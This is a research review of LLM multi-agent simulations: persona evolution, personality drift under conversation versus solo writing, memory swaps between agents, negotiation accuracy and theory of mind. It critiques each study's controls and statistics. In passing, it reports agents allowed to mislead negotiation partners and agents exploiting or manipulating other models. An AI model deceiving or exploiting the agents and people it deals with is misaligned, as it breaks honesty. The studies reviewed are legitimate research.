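Zeng and colleagues attribute the split to feedback from the payoffs, in which cooperation and defection each become more profitable as they spread. That is plausible for repeated games, but two other processes could contribute. The first is chance in which agents reproduce. If the software had chosen the 15 survivors at random, more than 80 per cent of pairs of agents would still share an ancestor after 50 generations, so a population can become more uniform even when payoffs don't affect who survives.

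Rewording could also push behaviour to the extremes by itself. One of the original descriptions is of an agent that values collaboration but watches for betrayal. In one experiment this description gradually became "Team-oriented with strong ethical values", and the agent cooperated in all 20 recorded decisions. In another it became "Cautious and selective in building trust", and the agent never cooperated. Both times the model had dropped half of a balanced description, as it might do whenever it has to be brief. With DeepSeek-V3, doubling the chance of mutation raised the number of cooperative runs from 10 to 15 out of 16, possibly because this model's rewordings lean towards cooperation.

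The choice of model could matter even more than these settings. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) found that GPT-5 Mini defected 33 times more often than GPT-4o Mini. A sentence that spreads among agents running one model might die out among agents running its successor.

Zeng and colleagues also gave their agents a Big Five personality inventory. The trait most strongly correlated with the rate of cooperation was agreeableness for DeepSeek-V3 (0.92) and openness for GLM-4-Air (0.82). Agreeableness is the best predictor in human experiments, so only DeepSeek-V3 matched people in this respect. By sorting the GLM-4-Air agents into two groups using openness scores alone, the researchers identified the mostly cooperative ones with 93 per cent accuracy.

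These links are much stronger than the near-zero ones that Kocielnik and colleagues found between Big Five answers and behaviour, because both the inventory prompt and the game prompt told the model to act as if it had the personality in the description. The descriptions were largely about cooperation, and a sentence about teamwork makes a model both agree that it is helpful and choose to cooperate. The researchers themselves mention this kind of priming as a possible mechanism. The inventory prompt in their appendix also mistakenly defines both ends of the scale, 0 and 6, as "completely disagree". If the agents received this version, they must have guessed what a 6 meant.

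### Separating the rule from its effects

*TerraLingua* (2026) is a more recent simulation with inherited personalities. Parents pass on slightly altered numerical scores for traits such as honesty and neuroticism. To test whether success in such a world shapes the population, researchers need a comparison in which inheritance and mutation continue but success has no effect.

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison with working instructions instead of personalities. Twenty agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved arithmetic problems for money. When one went bankrupt, the software replaced it with a new agent whose system prompt was a reworded copy of a successful agent's. The agents knew nothing about the payment rules and had no memory.

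In a market that fined wrong answers, accuracy rose from 37 to 94 per cent over 25 rounds. In a market that charged for every token an agent wrote, it fell from 37 to 10 per cent, because prompts such as "You are a silent calculator" saved money by suppressing the working that led to correct answers. In the neutral condition, the software removed two agents at random each round, and accuracy rose from 38 to 67 per cent. With only ten runs, this rise was not statistically significant, but without the neutral condition, a researcher who saw only the first market might credit competition with an improvement that partly came from the model's habit of writing more careful prompts. Final accuracy in both markets differed significantly from 67 per cent, so Pilgrim and colleagues can attribute the changes in accuracy to selection.

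Neither Suzuki and Arita nor Zeng and colleagues included a neutral condition. Their results show that payoffs, inheritance and a language model's rewordings can together produce cooperative or selfish populations, but not how much each contributes. The classroom simulation in *EvoAgents* comes closer to separating a rule from its effects, because both groups of students followed the same rule but were treated differently. Repeating the simulation with more classrooms could show how a teacher's attention affects agents that follow this rule.

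No version of these experiments can show that agents change without being programmed to. In *Evolving Agents*, for example, the program would rewrite Benjamin's persona at the end of the day even if he had met nobody. Testing for unprogrammed change requires agents without a rewriting step or a breeding scheme, like the identical agents that Takata, Masumori and Ikegami placed on an empty grid.

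## Does social interaction cause the change, and what carries it?

To find out whether talking to others changes an agent, researchers need to compare it with copies that do everything except talk. Takata, Masumori and Ikegami came close by blocking their agents' messages, but only counted the resulting personality types. Zheng and colleagues built SocCogEval around this comparison, and their agents have no rewriting step that would guarantee a change. Agents that talked for 30 rounds changed their answers to a personality questionnaire more than agents that did nothing. But agents that spent the 30 rounds writing alone showed about three quarters of that effect.

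### One experiment in six versions

Each run has eight agents that share one model, Qwen3-122B, and one system prompt. They sit on a committee that must divide a budget among five areas. In the Greenfield scenario, the budget is a $10 million community grant for purposes such as education, healthcare and green spaces. In the Riverton scenario, it is $5 million to help a manufacturing and technology firm adopt AI. An agent may also receive a brief, which is a private document with data that favour certain priorities. One Greenfield brief is about education, and the other is about wellbeing, green space and mental health.

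In the main condition, C2, four agents have one brief and four have the other, and agents talk only within their own group. In every round, the software pairs them at random for a six-message conversation. The model then extracts notes from the conversations, and the software stores the notes in memory. Before the first round and after the last, the agents fill in the BFI-10, whose questions have nothing to do with budgets. The table gives the average drift, summed over the five traits.

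| Condition | Briefs | What the agents do for 30 rounds | Runs per scenario | Drift, Greenfield | Drift, Riverton |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C2 | Two different ones | Talk | 8 | 1.68 | 1.63 |
| C3 | None | Talk | 5 | 2.41 | 1.36 |
| C4 | Two different ones | Nothing | 5 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| C5 | None | Nothing | 3 | 1.19 | 0.98 |
| C6 | Two different ones | Write alone | 5 | 1.45 | 1.43 |

In another condition, C1, all eight agents have the same brief and can talk to anyone. C1 differs from C2 in two ways at once, so Zheng and colleagues use it only for description.

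The main comparison is between C2 and C4, which use the same briefs, with and without conversation. Conversation raised drift by 0.917 in Greenfield and 0.912 in Riverton, or about 0.18 points per trait, which is roughly two extra one-point changes in ten answers.

The effect is small but consistent. In Greenfield, the talking run with the least drift (1.38) still drifted more than the silent run with the most (1.19). To see how easily chance could produce such a gap, Zheng and colleagues took all 13 run averages and tried all 1,287 ways of labelling five of them "no conversation". The true labelling gives the largest difference between the two groups, so the p-value is 1/1,287, or 0.0008. In Riverton it is 0.0039.

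The direction of the change depended on the scenario. Compared with agents that had only a brief, the talking agents in Greenfield became more extraverted (by 0.30) and more neurotic (by 0.36), in all eight runs. In Riverton they became less agreeable (by 0.26, in all eight runs) and less open (by 0.36, in seven). The topic or tone of the discussion probably influenced which traits changed. The result is evidence of drift but not of differentiation, so the eight agents may have been as alike at the end as at the start.

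One Riverton agent, whose extraversion fell by a full point, is a typical case. By the last round it was calling the 20 per cent share for employee support a "Human Readiness Shield", in line with its group's consensus, and had changed its allocation to four of the five areas. Its counterpart in C4, which had the same brief but no conversations, gave the same allocation and personality answers both times. It is unclear why a plan for employee support should make an agent describe itself as less outgoing.

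### The same agents, writing alone

Over 30 rounds of conversation, an agent not only interacts with others but also considers the budget many times and builds up a long record of this in its memory. The solo condition, C6, keeps this record but removes the partners. In each round, an agent reasons about the budget in private, reconsiders its reasoning from another angle, and writes down the allocation it now thinks best. The instructions forbid it to address, quote, predict or simulate anyone else. A run uses 720 model calls for this writing and 240 for extracting notes, the same totals as in C2.

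The solo agents drifted more than agents with only a brief, by 0.688 in Greenfield (p = 0.016) and 0.713 in Riverton (p = 0.008). This is 75 and 78 per cent of the increase Zheng and colleagues found with conversation. The talking agents drifted more than the solo agents, by 0.230 and 0.200, but neither difference is statistically significant (p = 0.14 and 0.39).

Partners may still contribute to the change. The 95 per cent confidence intervals for the remaining difference run from −0.03 to 0.48 in Greenfield and from −0.10 to 0.51 in Riverton, so the data are compatible both with no social contribution and with one that makes up slightly more than half of the total effect. A rough calculation from the run averages suggests that an experiment would need about 20 runs per condition in Greenfield and 40 in Riverton to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting differences this small. Zheng and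 colleagues had eight talking and five solo runs in each scenario.

They conclude that solo writing reproduces "part" of the shift and that their design lets them attribute the drift to interaction. The second claim goes too far. The design shows only that 30 rounds of activity change the answers, and most of that change also appears when agents write alone.

Even if the remaining difference is real, social interaction might not be the cause. In each round, a talking agent writes three messages and reads three from its partner, while a solo agent writes three and reads only its own. The difference may come from the talking agents having more text to remember. Zheng and colleagues matched the number of calls to the model but did not record how long the messages in C2 were. A useful control would have an agent read a recorded conversation from another run without being able to reply. If it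 drifted as much as the talking agents, reading someone else's words would be enough to cause the change.

Other researchers have also found that models can change without a partner. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, gave models up to 80,000 words of conservative or progressive writing and asked political questions before and after. Grok 4 shifted on 27.2 per cent of the questions, and the actions it chose in related tasks shifted in 23.3 per cent of cases. GPT-5 shifted on 13.5 per cent of the questions after reading, but on 54.7 per cent after ten rounds of debate with another model. This gap can't all be attributed to the debating partner, because the debates were about moral dilemmas and safety rather than politics, and the researchers had chosen safety questions on which the two models disagreed.

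Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, found a similar pattern in the content of conversations rather than in personality. They let three copies of a model talk for up to 1,000 rounds without a topic. The meaning of the text moved away from its starting point at first and then levelled off, although new words kept appearing. A single model that received only its own earlier text changed in the same way, so again the change did not require partners.

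Interaction can also have no measurable effect. In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) studied Moltbook, a social network with more than two million registered agents. They compared agents' posts before and after the agents commented on someone else's post. On average, the later posts were no closer in meaning to the post they had commented on than the earlier ones were. The result was much the same for randomly chosen posts that the agents had not commented on. Upvotes made no difference either. This observational study measured post content, so it could have missed a change in personality. Many of the agents may also no longer have had the exchange in their prompts when they wrote their next posts, in which case nothing could have carried its influence into those posts.

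### What partners do change

In SocCogEval, the clearest effect of having partners is on wording. Zheng and colleagues asked the agents about their beliefs every five rounds, without storing the answers in the agents' memory. They then measured the word overlap between answers from agents in the same group and subtracted the overlap between answers from agents in different groups. In Greenfield, this difference rose from 0.059 at round 5 to 0.087 at round 30 in C2, and from 0.027 to 0.109 among talking agents without briefs. It also rose in both conditions in Riverton. Among solo agents, it barely changed in Greenfield (0.026 to 0.024) and fell in Riverton (0.020 to 0.004).

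Agents that talk to each other pick up a common vocabulary, as Frisch and Giulianelli's storytellers did. Together with the solo result, this suggests that most of the change in an agent's answers may come from accumulated text, whoever wrote it, while partners influence what the text is about and how the agent phrases it. This is an interpretation, and the wording analysis behind it is descriptive, but it fits the numbers better than the idea that social interaction itself reshapes personality.

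Agents also predicted their own group's decisions better than the other group's. After the discussion, each agent predicted how one named member of each group would divide 100 percentage points among the five areas. In Greenfield, the average error per area was 4.18 points for the agent's own group and 7.10 for the other. In Riverton, the errors were 3.25 and 6.15. Without briefs, the own-group advantage was smaller, at 0.69 points in Greenfield and 2.36 in Riverton.

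There are two simpler explanations for this than agents getting to know each other. The first is that the predictor's prompt contains information about the group it has talked to and none about the other group. Zheng and colleagues recognise this, call the result an "exposed-peer predictive advantage", and say the next control should give agents equal information about both targets.

Second, the agent may just predict its own answer for everyone. Members of a group share a brief and converge as they talk, so this would make the agent more accurate about its own group. Comparing each prediction with the agent's own allocation would show how much of the advantage this explains.

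### Checking the baseline, the sampling and the memory

The agents in C5, which had neither a brief nor a conversation, drifted more than the agents with a brief, by 0.43 in Greenfield and 0.27 in Riverton, even though they should have drifted least. These differences are more likely due to chance than to the brief, because C5 has only three runs per scenario and neither difference is statistically significant. If the brief does have an effect, it might steady an agent's answers by giving it a definite point of view.

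Another part of the study supports this. Zheng and colleagues ran a second set of untouched agents with the note-taking part of the memory switched off. This should have made almost no difference, because an agent that has had no conversations has nothing to take notes on. Yet in Greenfield these agents drifted by 0.77, compared with 1.19 in the first set. Two sets of agents in almost the same situation therefore differed by as much as the agents with and without a brief.

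The size of the main effect depends on the baseline. Compared with C5, the talking agents in C2 drifted only 0.49 more in Greenfield (p = 0.03) and 0.65 more in Riverton (p = 0.055). C4 is still the better baseline for the effect of conversation because it holds the briefs constant and has more runs. But the difference between the two baselines' results is a reason not to treat 0.92 as precise.

Random sampling does not explain the effect. Zheng and colleagues took the saved agents from C2 and C4 and repeated the questionnaire at temperature zero. The C4 agents, whose prompts had not changed, showed no drift. The C2 agents, which had talked, drifted by 1.23 in Greenfield and 1.09 in Riverton.

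However, this retest leaves the main question open because it shows only that new text in the prompt moved the scores. Tosato and colleagues found that just reordering the questions was enough to shift scores. The retest covered only C2 and C4. Retesting the solo agents in the same way would have been more informative, because their prompts had also changed.

The change could also have come from the note-taking software, which in the main experiment turns conversations into structured notes about social relations. A faulty module could write something that later affects the personality answers. When the notes were replaced with word-for-word excerpts from the conversations, the talking agents drifted by 2.48 in Greenfield and 1.85 in Riverton, more than with the notes. This suggests that the notes did not create the effect and may have damped it, but the evidence is tentative because there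 were only three runs on each side. Six runs can be split into two groups of three in only 20 ways, so this test cannot produce a p-value below 0.10, whatever the results.

Zheng and colleagues also compared C2 with C4 on five other models, with three runs per condition and scenario. Conversation increased the average drift over the two scenarios in all five models, by between 0.09 (GPT-4.1-mini) and 3.13 (Qwen3-VL-32B). If conversation had no effect, the chance of an increase in all five would be 1 in 32. Three runs are too few to test each model separately, so the researchers then ran five models, three of them new, eight times each with conversation and five times each without.

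| Model | Extra drift, Greenfield | p | Extra drift, Riverton | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.65 | 0.0008 | 1.29 | 0.0008 |
| Seed-2.0-mini | 0.63 | 0.0008 | 0.84 | 0.0008 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.53 | 0.11 | 1.13 | 0.0008 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.30 | 0.48 |

The GLM result means little because that model's retest noise is so high. GPT-4.1-mini's answers are fairly stable on retest, so a change the size of DeepSeek's would have been easy to see, but there was almost none. How much an agent changes therefore depends heavily on its model. Only the original Qwen model went through the solo condition, so the positive results in the table could come from accumulated text alone.

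### Why eight agents are one observation

SocCogEval compares averages of whole runs, not individual agents. Suppose one of eight agents writes a gloomy sentence about the budget in the second round. Its partner repeats it, the phrase spreads through the group, and by the end all eight agents score higher on neuroticism. Those eight scores all result from one chance event, so they are not eight separate confirmations.

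Statisticians call this mistake pseudoreplication. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) explains it with a simulated wireless network, where a million data packets from one run with one random seed are one experimental unit observed a million times. The remedy is to reduce each run to a single number, such as its average drift, and calculate all uncertainty from those numbers.

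If the agents within a run are similar to each other, the number of independent agents that a study effectively has is

effective number = number of agents ÷ (1 + (agents per run − 1) × correlation within runs)

The largest correlation that Zheng and colleagues estimated was 0.129. With eight agents per run, that correlation means dividing the number of agents by about 1.9, so 40 agents provide only as much information as about 21 independent ones.

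Oddly, that correlation comes from C4 in Greenfield, where the agents never spoke to each other. For the talking agents in the same scenario, the estimate was slightly below zero. Despite the paper's title, *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, these figures don't show that conversation made the agents' drift more interdependent. With five to eight runs per condition, the estimates are probably too rough to show such an effect. The reason to count runs rather than agents comes from the study's design, because agents that read each other's messages can influence each other and so can't be assumed to be independent.

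The paper does not always follow its own advice, since it calculates the p-values for the predictions about group members as if all 64 agents in a scenario were independent. Those p-values are as low as 0.0000000006. With the eight runs as the unit, the same test could not give a value below 1/256, or about 0.004. The advantage might well still hold, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the reported p-values suggest.

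A single run can show that something is possible, such as a town of agents inventing a treasure hunt. It cannot show how often this happens, or that a particular feature of the town caused it. Takata and colleagues' table of personality types, the classroom in *EvoAgents* and Emergence AI's five towns all have this limitation. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) instead describes 30 runs of a simulated technology forum that differ only in their random seeds, so each result comes with a confidence interval.

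### The same world ten times

In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, Alisch, Murthy and colleagues did this for a small society. Fifty agents, each with its own persona and no task, could post on a public feed, send private messages or join group workspaces. They ran on Qwen3.5-122B and chose what to record in their own memories. The researchers started this world ten times from the same state, for a total of about 700 simulated hours. At fixed times they copied every agent and tested the copies outside the world, so the tests could not affect what happened next.

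In all ten worlds, agents first contacted many others and then settled on a few. A pair counted as sustained once it had been in contact for seven hours in a row. An average world produced about 81 sustained pairs out of 1,225 possible ones. Across the ten worlds, 544 different pairs were sustained at least once, 370 of them in only one world. Almost half of the sustained pairs in an average world were therefore sustained in none of the other nine. A researcher with a single world would have seen the general pattern correctly, but could also have given persuasive explanations for friendships that were mostly due to chance.

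Twenty-three pairs became sustained in four or more worlds, compared with about 12 expected if each agent had kept the same number of partners but the partners had been random. Similar personalities did not explain which pairs lasted. The emotions and traits that two agents expressed in their first two hours of contact predicted this better, but added almost nothing to a prediction based on how much the two wrote to each other.

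Repeating a simulated world shows which results are typical of that set-up, but the set-up itself may be unusual. When Alisch and colleagues ran ten worlds with the same personas on Llama 4 Scout, no pair became sustained in more than three of them. They also set a generous standard for stability, counting a measure as stable across worlds even if its standard deviation is as much as 71 per cent of its average.

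### Exchanging personas and memories

An agent in these worlds has a fixed persona and a growing memory. To see how much each contributes to its behaviour, Alisch and colleagues swapped memories between agents and left the personas in place. For a separate world, they had created a 51st agent with a strongly authoritarian persona. They swapped this agent's memory with that of each of twenty ordinary agents, using memories saved at ten points in time.

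The modified agents then completed 40 tasks, which yielded 105 measures of personality and behaviour. The researchers combined these into a distance from the average ordinary agent, scaled so that 0 is that average and 1 is the most extreme result of the unmodified authoritarian agent.

| Persona | Memory | Average distance |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 0.19 |
| Ordinary | Authoritarian | 0.60 |
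| Authoritarian | Ordinary | 0.57 |
| Authoritarian | Authoritarian | 0.90 |

Alisch and colleagues say that either exchange moves the recipient about 60 per cent of the way to its donor. In the table, the authoritarian memory moves an ordinary agent 59 per cent of the way from the first row to the last, and the authoritarian persona moves it 53 per cent. The memory had the larger effect in 15 of the 20 pairs (p = 0.02), but the difference is small.

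Some effect of this kind was inevitable, because agents on the same model differ only in their text. The new finding is that memory mattered at least as much as the persona, although designers usually treat the persona as the definition of an agent's character and the memory as storage.

This result is less general than it looks, because all twenty pairs have the same authoritarian donor, and so the same unusual memory, in the same world and on the same model. Alisch and colleagues name this as the main gap and say that with other donors the persona might outweigh the memory, or the reverse. The distance is also an imperfect measure of resemblance, because an agent can be far from the average without being close to the donor. This is less of a concern here because the modified agents lie between the two groups on the researchers' two-dimensional map of the results.

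A more basic problem is that the authoritarian agent's persona influenced what it wrote in its memory. If it noted that people need firm leadership, the note would act like a second persona for another agent that received it. The exchange therefore shows that a memory can carry a character, but not that contact with other agents produced that character.

### Agents that wake up with someone else's past

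To test whether swapping memories also affects behavior in a running world, Alisch and colleagues restarted the authoritarian agent's world from its final state, this time swapping conversation histories as well. The authoritarian agent had stopped communicating by then, and in an unmodified continuation it took no actions for 24 hours. An ordinary agent given its memories and conversation history also took none, although the ordinary agent's persona was unchanged. The authoritarian agent took 4 actions when given the ordinary agent's memories and conversation history, compared with 49 for the ordinary agent itself.

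Swapping the pasts of two active agents, Leonard and Jacquelynn, is more revealing because neither was extreme. With Leonard's past, Jacquelynn sent 1,148 messages to particular agents instead of 53, and 37 per cent of them went to Leonard's former regular partners. Within a day, one of these partners, Mary, had stopped addressing Leonard and begun writing to Jacquelynn, so part of the relationship had moved with the text of Leonard's past.

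Across the four agents that received another agent's past, the choice between public posts and private messages moved 93 per cent of the way to the donor's habit. It moved only 13 per cent of the way in the two agents that received another agent's persona. The level of activity moved about equally in both groups. These figures come from six agents in one world, and the researchers transferred the conversation history along with the memory, so the effects of the two can't be separated. A model given a long record of an agent's inactivity is likely to continue that pattern, whatever the notes in memory contain.

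### Does the content of the memory matter?

If any extra text can shift an agent's answers, then a memory might change an agent without carrying anything in particular. Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, came up against this problem. Tallam replaced an agent's cautious self-description with a decisive one, let the agent build up memories of users who rewarded speed and confidence, and then restored the cautious description. Another model rated the agent's decisiveness at 2.0 originally, 7.0 after the edit and the memories, and 5.4 after the restoration. The share of the change that remained was

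(5.4 − 2.0) ÷ (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68

or about two thirds. This was a small experiment with five tasks and one model. In a follow-up with two models, the memory consisted of 50 general technical questions and answers that had nothing to do with being decisive. After Tallam restored the original description, the agents' answers were still about as far from the originals as when the description alone had changed. The short entries may have encouraged short answers, but it is also possible that any change of context would have had this effect, and Tallam says that the follow-up cannot tell these explanations apart.

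Comparing the effects of a memory with those of a neutral one can show whether the memory's content changes an agent's behaviour. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) stored preferences such as thrift, impatience or a taste for risk in agents' memories. They then gave the agents tasks to which these preferences were irrelevant and checked the settings they chose when using software tools. Depending on the model, the settings were worse in 38 to 83 per cent of cases, compared with 5 to 12 per cent with neutral memories. All eight models showed the effect. The researchers had refined their 105 scenarios to provoke this failure, so it is probably rarer in ordinary use. But the comparison rules out the explanation that any added text would have the same effect, and the study measured the agents' actions rather than their answers to a questionnaire.

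A memory can therefore have a lasting influence, and its content matters. The solo agents in SocCogEval suggest that an agent can produce most of the drift by writing to itself, without other agents. The ten repeated worlds could be used to test this more directly, because they contain ten copies of each agent with the same persona but different social histories. Swapping memories between two copies would test the effect of the memories while holding the persona constant. Adding a copy that had spent the same hours writing alone would show how much of the difference depended on other agents.

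## Do agents model each other's minds, and does this change their personalities?

LLM agents can infer some of what their partners want, but much of their apparent insight comes from the conversation's text or from their own preferences. No experiment appears to have tested whether these inferences change an agent's personality. The closest experiments added or removed a step of reasoning about others, then measured roles, guesses or believability rather than personality traits.

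### How an inference could change an agent

People use theory of mind to anticipate how others will react before they act, as van Duijn and colleagues point out. In an agent society, this could end up changing the agent that makes the inference. Take B, the reserved baker:

1. B infers that A, who has come in looking tired, wants cheering up.
2. B acts on this by telling a joke instead of just handing over the loaf.
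3. A laughs and stays to talk, which A would not otherwise have done.
4. The harness stores "A laughed at B's joke" in B's memory, and the line can appear in B's later prompts.

After several such mornings, B might give more extraverted answers on a personality inventory. That change is plausible, because swapping agents' memories changed their behaviour in *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*. It is harder to establish that B inferred anything about A, because B might have told the joke only because of the older line in its memory about keeping the queue laughing.

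An agent's inference about another agent can affect their interactions even when it is wrong. If B wrongly infers that A dislikes it and becomes curt, A may well reply coldly, and that reply also goes into memory. How accurately agents read each other is therefore a separate question from whether their inferences change later interactions.

In most simulations, it is hard to judge how accurately agents model each other's minds. Zheng and colleagues found that agents predicted their own group's decisions better than the other group's, but the agents had also read much more about their own group, which may explain the difference. A better test would give one agent a hidden preference that the researcher knows and another agent has to work out.

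### Negotiations with known answers

In *Mind or Message?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) built such a test from 40 negotiations about job offers and supplier contracts. Each negotiation had five issues, and the agents could settle each at one of five levels. Each side had a private table that divided 100 points among the issues according to their importance to that side.

Two of the issues mattered more to one side than to the other, so both could gain by trading. On a third, the sides wanted opposite outcomes equally strongly. On a fourth, both wanted the same outcome and only had to notice that they agreed. The fifth mattered little to either side. Each issue had five possible levels, which made 3,125 possible deals, and the software calculated what each deal was worth to each side.

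Agents from two model families negotiated in 160 pairs. They were instructed to describe their priorities truthfully in half of the negotiations and were free to mislead in the other half.

The pairs reached agreement 96.2 per cent of the time, after about six turns on average, and the transcripts look like competent negotiations. But only 0.7 per cent of the deals were Pareto optimal, meaning that neither side could have done better without the other doing worse. The average deal wasted 20.5 per cent of the value available to the two sides together, and 76.6 per cent of deals missed the best outcome on the shared issue.

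A random choice among the deals acceptable to both sides would have wasted 24.1 per cent, so the agents gained a little by negotiating. But on the shared issue they did only about as well as a random choice, which would have missed the best outcome 75.2 per cent of the time. Allowing agents to mislead made little difference. People also tend to assume conflict where their interests coincide, so this mistake alone does not set agents apart from human negotiators.

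### What moved the agents' guesses

Li and colleagues then kept the transcripts fixed and had a model answer questions about them, such as which issue mattered most to the partner. Because the evidence in the transcripts stayed the same, the researchers could change one other thing at a time and see whether the answers changed.

| Who read the transcript, or what changed | Partner's top priority named correctly |
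|---|---|
| The negotiator | 51.2% |
| An outside analyst | 53.8% |
| An analyst whose own points matched the partner's | 66.6% |
| An analyst whose own points were opposed to the partner's | 51.6% |
| Partner's messages reworded to sound assertive | 52.5% |
| Partner's messages reworded to sound accommodating | 47.2% |
| Partner described as senior | 52.8% |
| Partner described as junior | 52.8% |

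The agents beat the 20 per cent expected from random guessing among five issues, so they learned something about their partners. But they did no better than an outsider who read the transcript of the negotiation.

The reader's own payoffs made the largest difference. The two analysts with altered payoffs read the same words and offers, so their answers would have matched if they had relied only on that evidence. Instead, their accuracy differed by 15 points. Li and colleagues attribute this to projection, in which the reader partly assumes that its partner shares its preferences. When their preferences do match, the assumption is right, and accuracy rises without any better inference.

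Projection can be a reasonable starting point, since people in similar positions often want similar things. But the result might also come from the model copying the largest number from the table in its prompt, much as Takata and colleagues' agents reused hashtags. Giving the model an uninvolved third person's table would help distinguish projection from copying. If its answers moved towards that table too, copying would be the better explanation.

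Projection does not explain every error either. Each side was supposed to refuse any deal worth less than 30 per cent of its maximum, so an agent that assumed its partner had the same limit would have been right. But the negotiators' estimates were wrong by an average of 22.9 points on a 100-point scale. The questions may not have reminded them of their own limit, however. Describing the partner as senior raised the estimates by 1.10 points and the average error by almost exactly as much, so most estimates must have been too high.

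Li and colleagues recommend reporting accuracy separately for partners with similar preferences and partners with opposed ones, because projection works well on similar partners. It may have worked well within the groups in SocCogEval for this reason.

### Predicting a mistaken belief

Li and colleagues also asked each agent what its partner believed the agent's top priority was. The agents' answers matched their partners' reported beliefs 72.5 per cent of the time, even though those beliefs were correct only 51.2 per cent of the time. If the agents had always assumed that their partners understood them correctly, their answers would have matched only 51.2 per cent of the time, so they must often have predicted their partners' mistakes.

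This resembles success on the false-belief test, in which a child has to predict that a character named Maxi will look in the wrong cupboard. But Li and colleagues give a simpler explanation, that both answers come from the same transcript. Suppose an agent cares most about price but keeps talking about delivery dates. A reader will probably guess that delivery matters most to it, and anyone with the same transcript can predict that guess. The agent can do so by keeping track of the conversation, without a separate model of its partner's mind.

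The design makes this explanation more likely because a single model answered all 2,880 questions, regardless of which models had negotiated. Predicting the partner's belief therefore meant predicting how the same model would answer a closely related question about the same text. A fairer test would have a different model answer for the partner.

People also have to infer what others want from what they say and do, so an agent that relies on the transcript doesn't necessarily lack theory of mind. Better evidence of theory of mind would be an agent that inferred an unstated motive, for example by suspecting that another agent kept talking about delivery to distract it from the price.

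It is also unclear how much the deals would have improved if the agents had read their partners more accurately. Pairs with above-median accuracy got the best outcome on the shared issue in 26.7 per cent of deals, compared with 18.8 per cent for the rest, but they wasted almost as much value overall (20.0 against 21.3 per cent). Li and colleagues measured accuracy only after the negotiations, so they present this as an association, not as an effect of understanding the partner.

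### Acting on what someone else believes

An inference can change an agent's experience only if the agent acts on it. In *Doing Things with Words*, Lombardi and Lenci (2025) tested this with 200 short simulations in Concordia, a framework in which a language model acts as game master and describes the consequences of agents' actions.

In one scenario, a speaker asks a listener, "Can you open the window?", but the handle is broken. The right response depends on who knows about the handle. If only the listener knows, the listener should explain that the window won't open. If only the speaker knows, the listener should try to open it. If both know, and each knows that the other knows, Lombardi and Lenci expect the listener to take the question literally, as asking whether the window can still be opened.

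Each scenario had five versions. Two repeated earlier versions but added a statement of what the speaker knew to the listener's memory. GPT-4o-mini then chose the listener's next action from four options. Its accuracy was consistently low, and adding the statement did not improve it. The model therefore had trouble using the speaker's belief as well as working it out.

The study is weaker evidence about theory of mind than this suggests. When only the speaker knows about the handle, the listener can choose correctly from its own belief alone, so errors there point to a more general problem with choosing actions. Some of the expected answers are also debatable, and the study reports no human scores for comparison. If both people know the handle is broken, for example, the question might be a joke or a request to repair it. The study tested one small model from 2024. The characters had randomly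 assigned Big Five traits, but the researchers did not test whether the simulation changed those traits.

Language models find it harder to track how a partner's mental state changes than to infer it at a single moment. In *Towards Dynamic Theory of Mind*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2025) wrote stories with five connected scenes and asked about the characters' beliefs, emotions, intentions and actions. GPT-4o correctly answered 87.5 per cent of questions about intentions in a single scene, compared with 79.0 per cent for people. It scored 51.9 per cent on questions about how intentions changed between scenes, compared with 73.8 per cent for people. In a society where personalities change, a model with this weakness could keep treating its partners as they used to be. GPT-4o was the best of the ten models tested, but all of them are now old, so the size of the gap may be out of date.

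### The case for functional theory of mind

Asking agents about their partners may be the wrong test. *Position* (Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes literal theory of mind, the ability to predict what another agent will do, from functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt to that agent. The researchers found that neither implies the other. One model, which they had trained to reason, adapted to its partners better than its predictions about them would suggest. Agents that give poor answers about their partners might therefore still treat each partner appropriately.

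Some evidence suggests that agents adapt to each other. *Testing LLM cooperation in Multi-Agent Simulation*, Jin's keynote abstract about simulated social dilemmas, describes agents that infer who they are dealing with and adjust their strategy, sometimes exploiting a particular model's weaknesses. In *Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind*, Choi and Yang (2025) found that language models reliably recognise models from their own family and from some prominent families, such as GPT and Claude. Knowing the partner's identity helped models adapt their prompts to it, but also made some of them easier to manipulate.

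Personality change may require only functional theory of mind. For B's experiences to differ, B has to treat a tired customer differently from a hurried one, but it doesn't have to be able to explain why. Adaptation alone doesn't show that an agent is modelling a mind, though. Tit for tat adapts to every partner by copying its last move, without representing what the partner wants. Similarly, a model that recognises Claude by its writing style may only be classifying text.

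*GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (2026) applies a stricter standard. A model with a coherent theory of mind should combine a character's beliefs, desires and the costs of each action in the same way across many situations. The researchers varied all three and compared GPT-4o's predictions with those of a formal model of human reasoning and of versions of that model with parts removed. They conclude that GPT-4o lacks core features of theory of mind.

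Evidence from inside the models is more favourable. Hieu Minh Nguyen's survey in the workshop volume *ToM4AI 2025* (edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments in which researchers used simple classifiers to read a character's beliefs from a model's activations. Changing those activations significantly affected the model's answers to false-belief questions. This suggests that models represent characters' beliefs when processing a story, but not that agents use such representations over days in a simulated town.

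### Adding and removing a theory-of-mind step

Some designers make the inference an explicit part of the harness. In *ToM-agent*, by Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), an agent keeps several guesses about its partner's beliefs, desires and intentions, each with a confidence level. It uses its best guess to predict the partner's next message, rates how similar the real message is, and revises its guesses. The program doesn't update the agent's description of itself, so any effect on the agent's own personality would have to come through the conversation.

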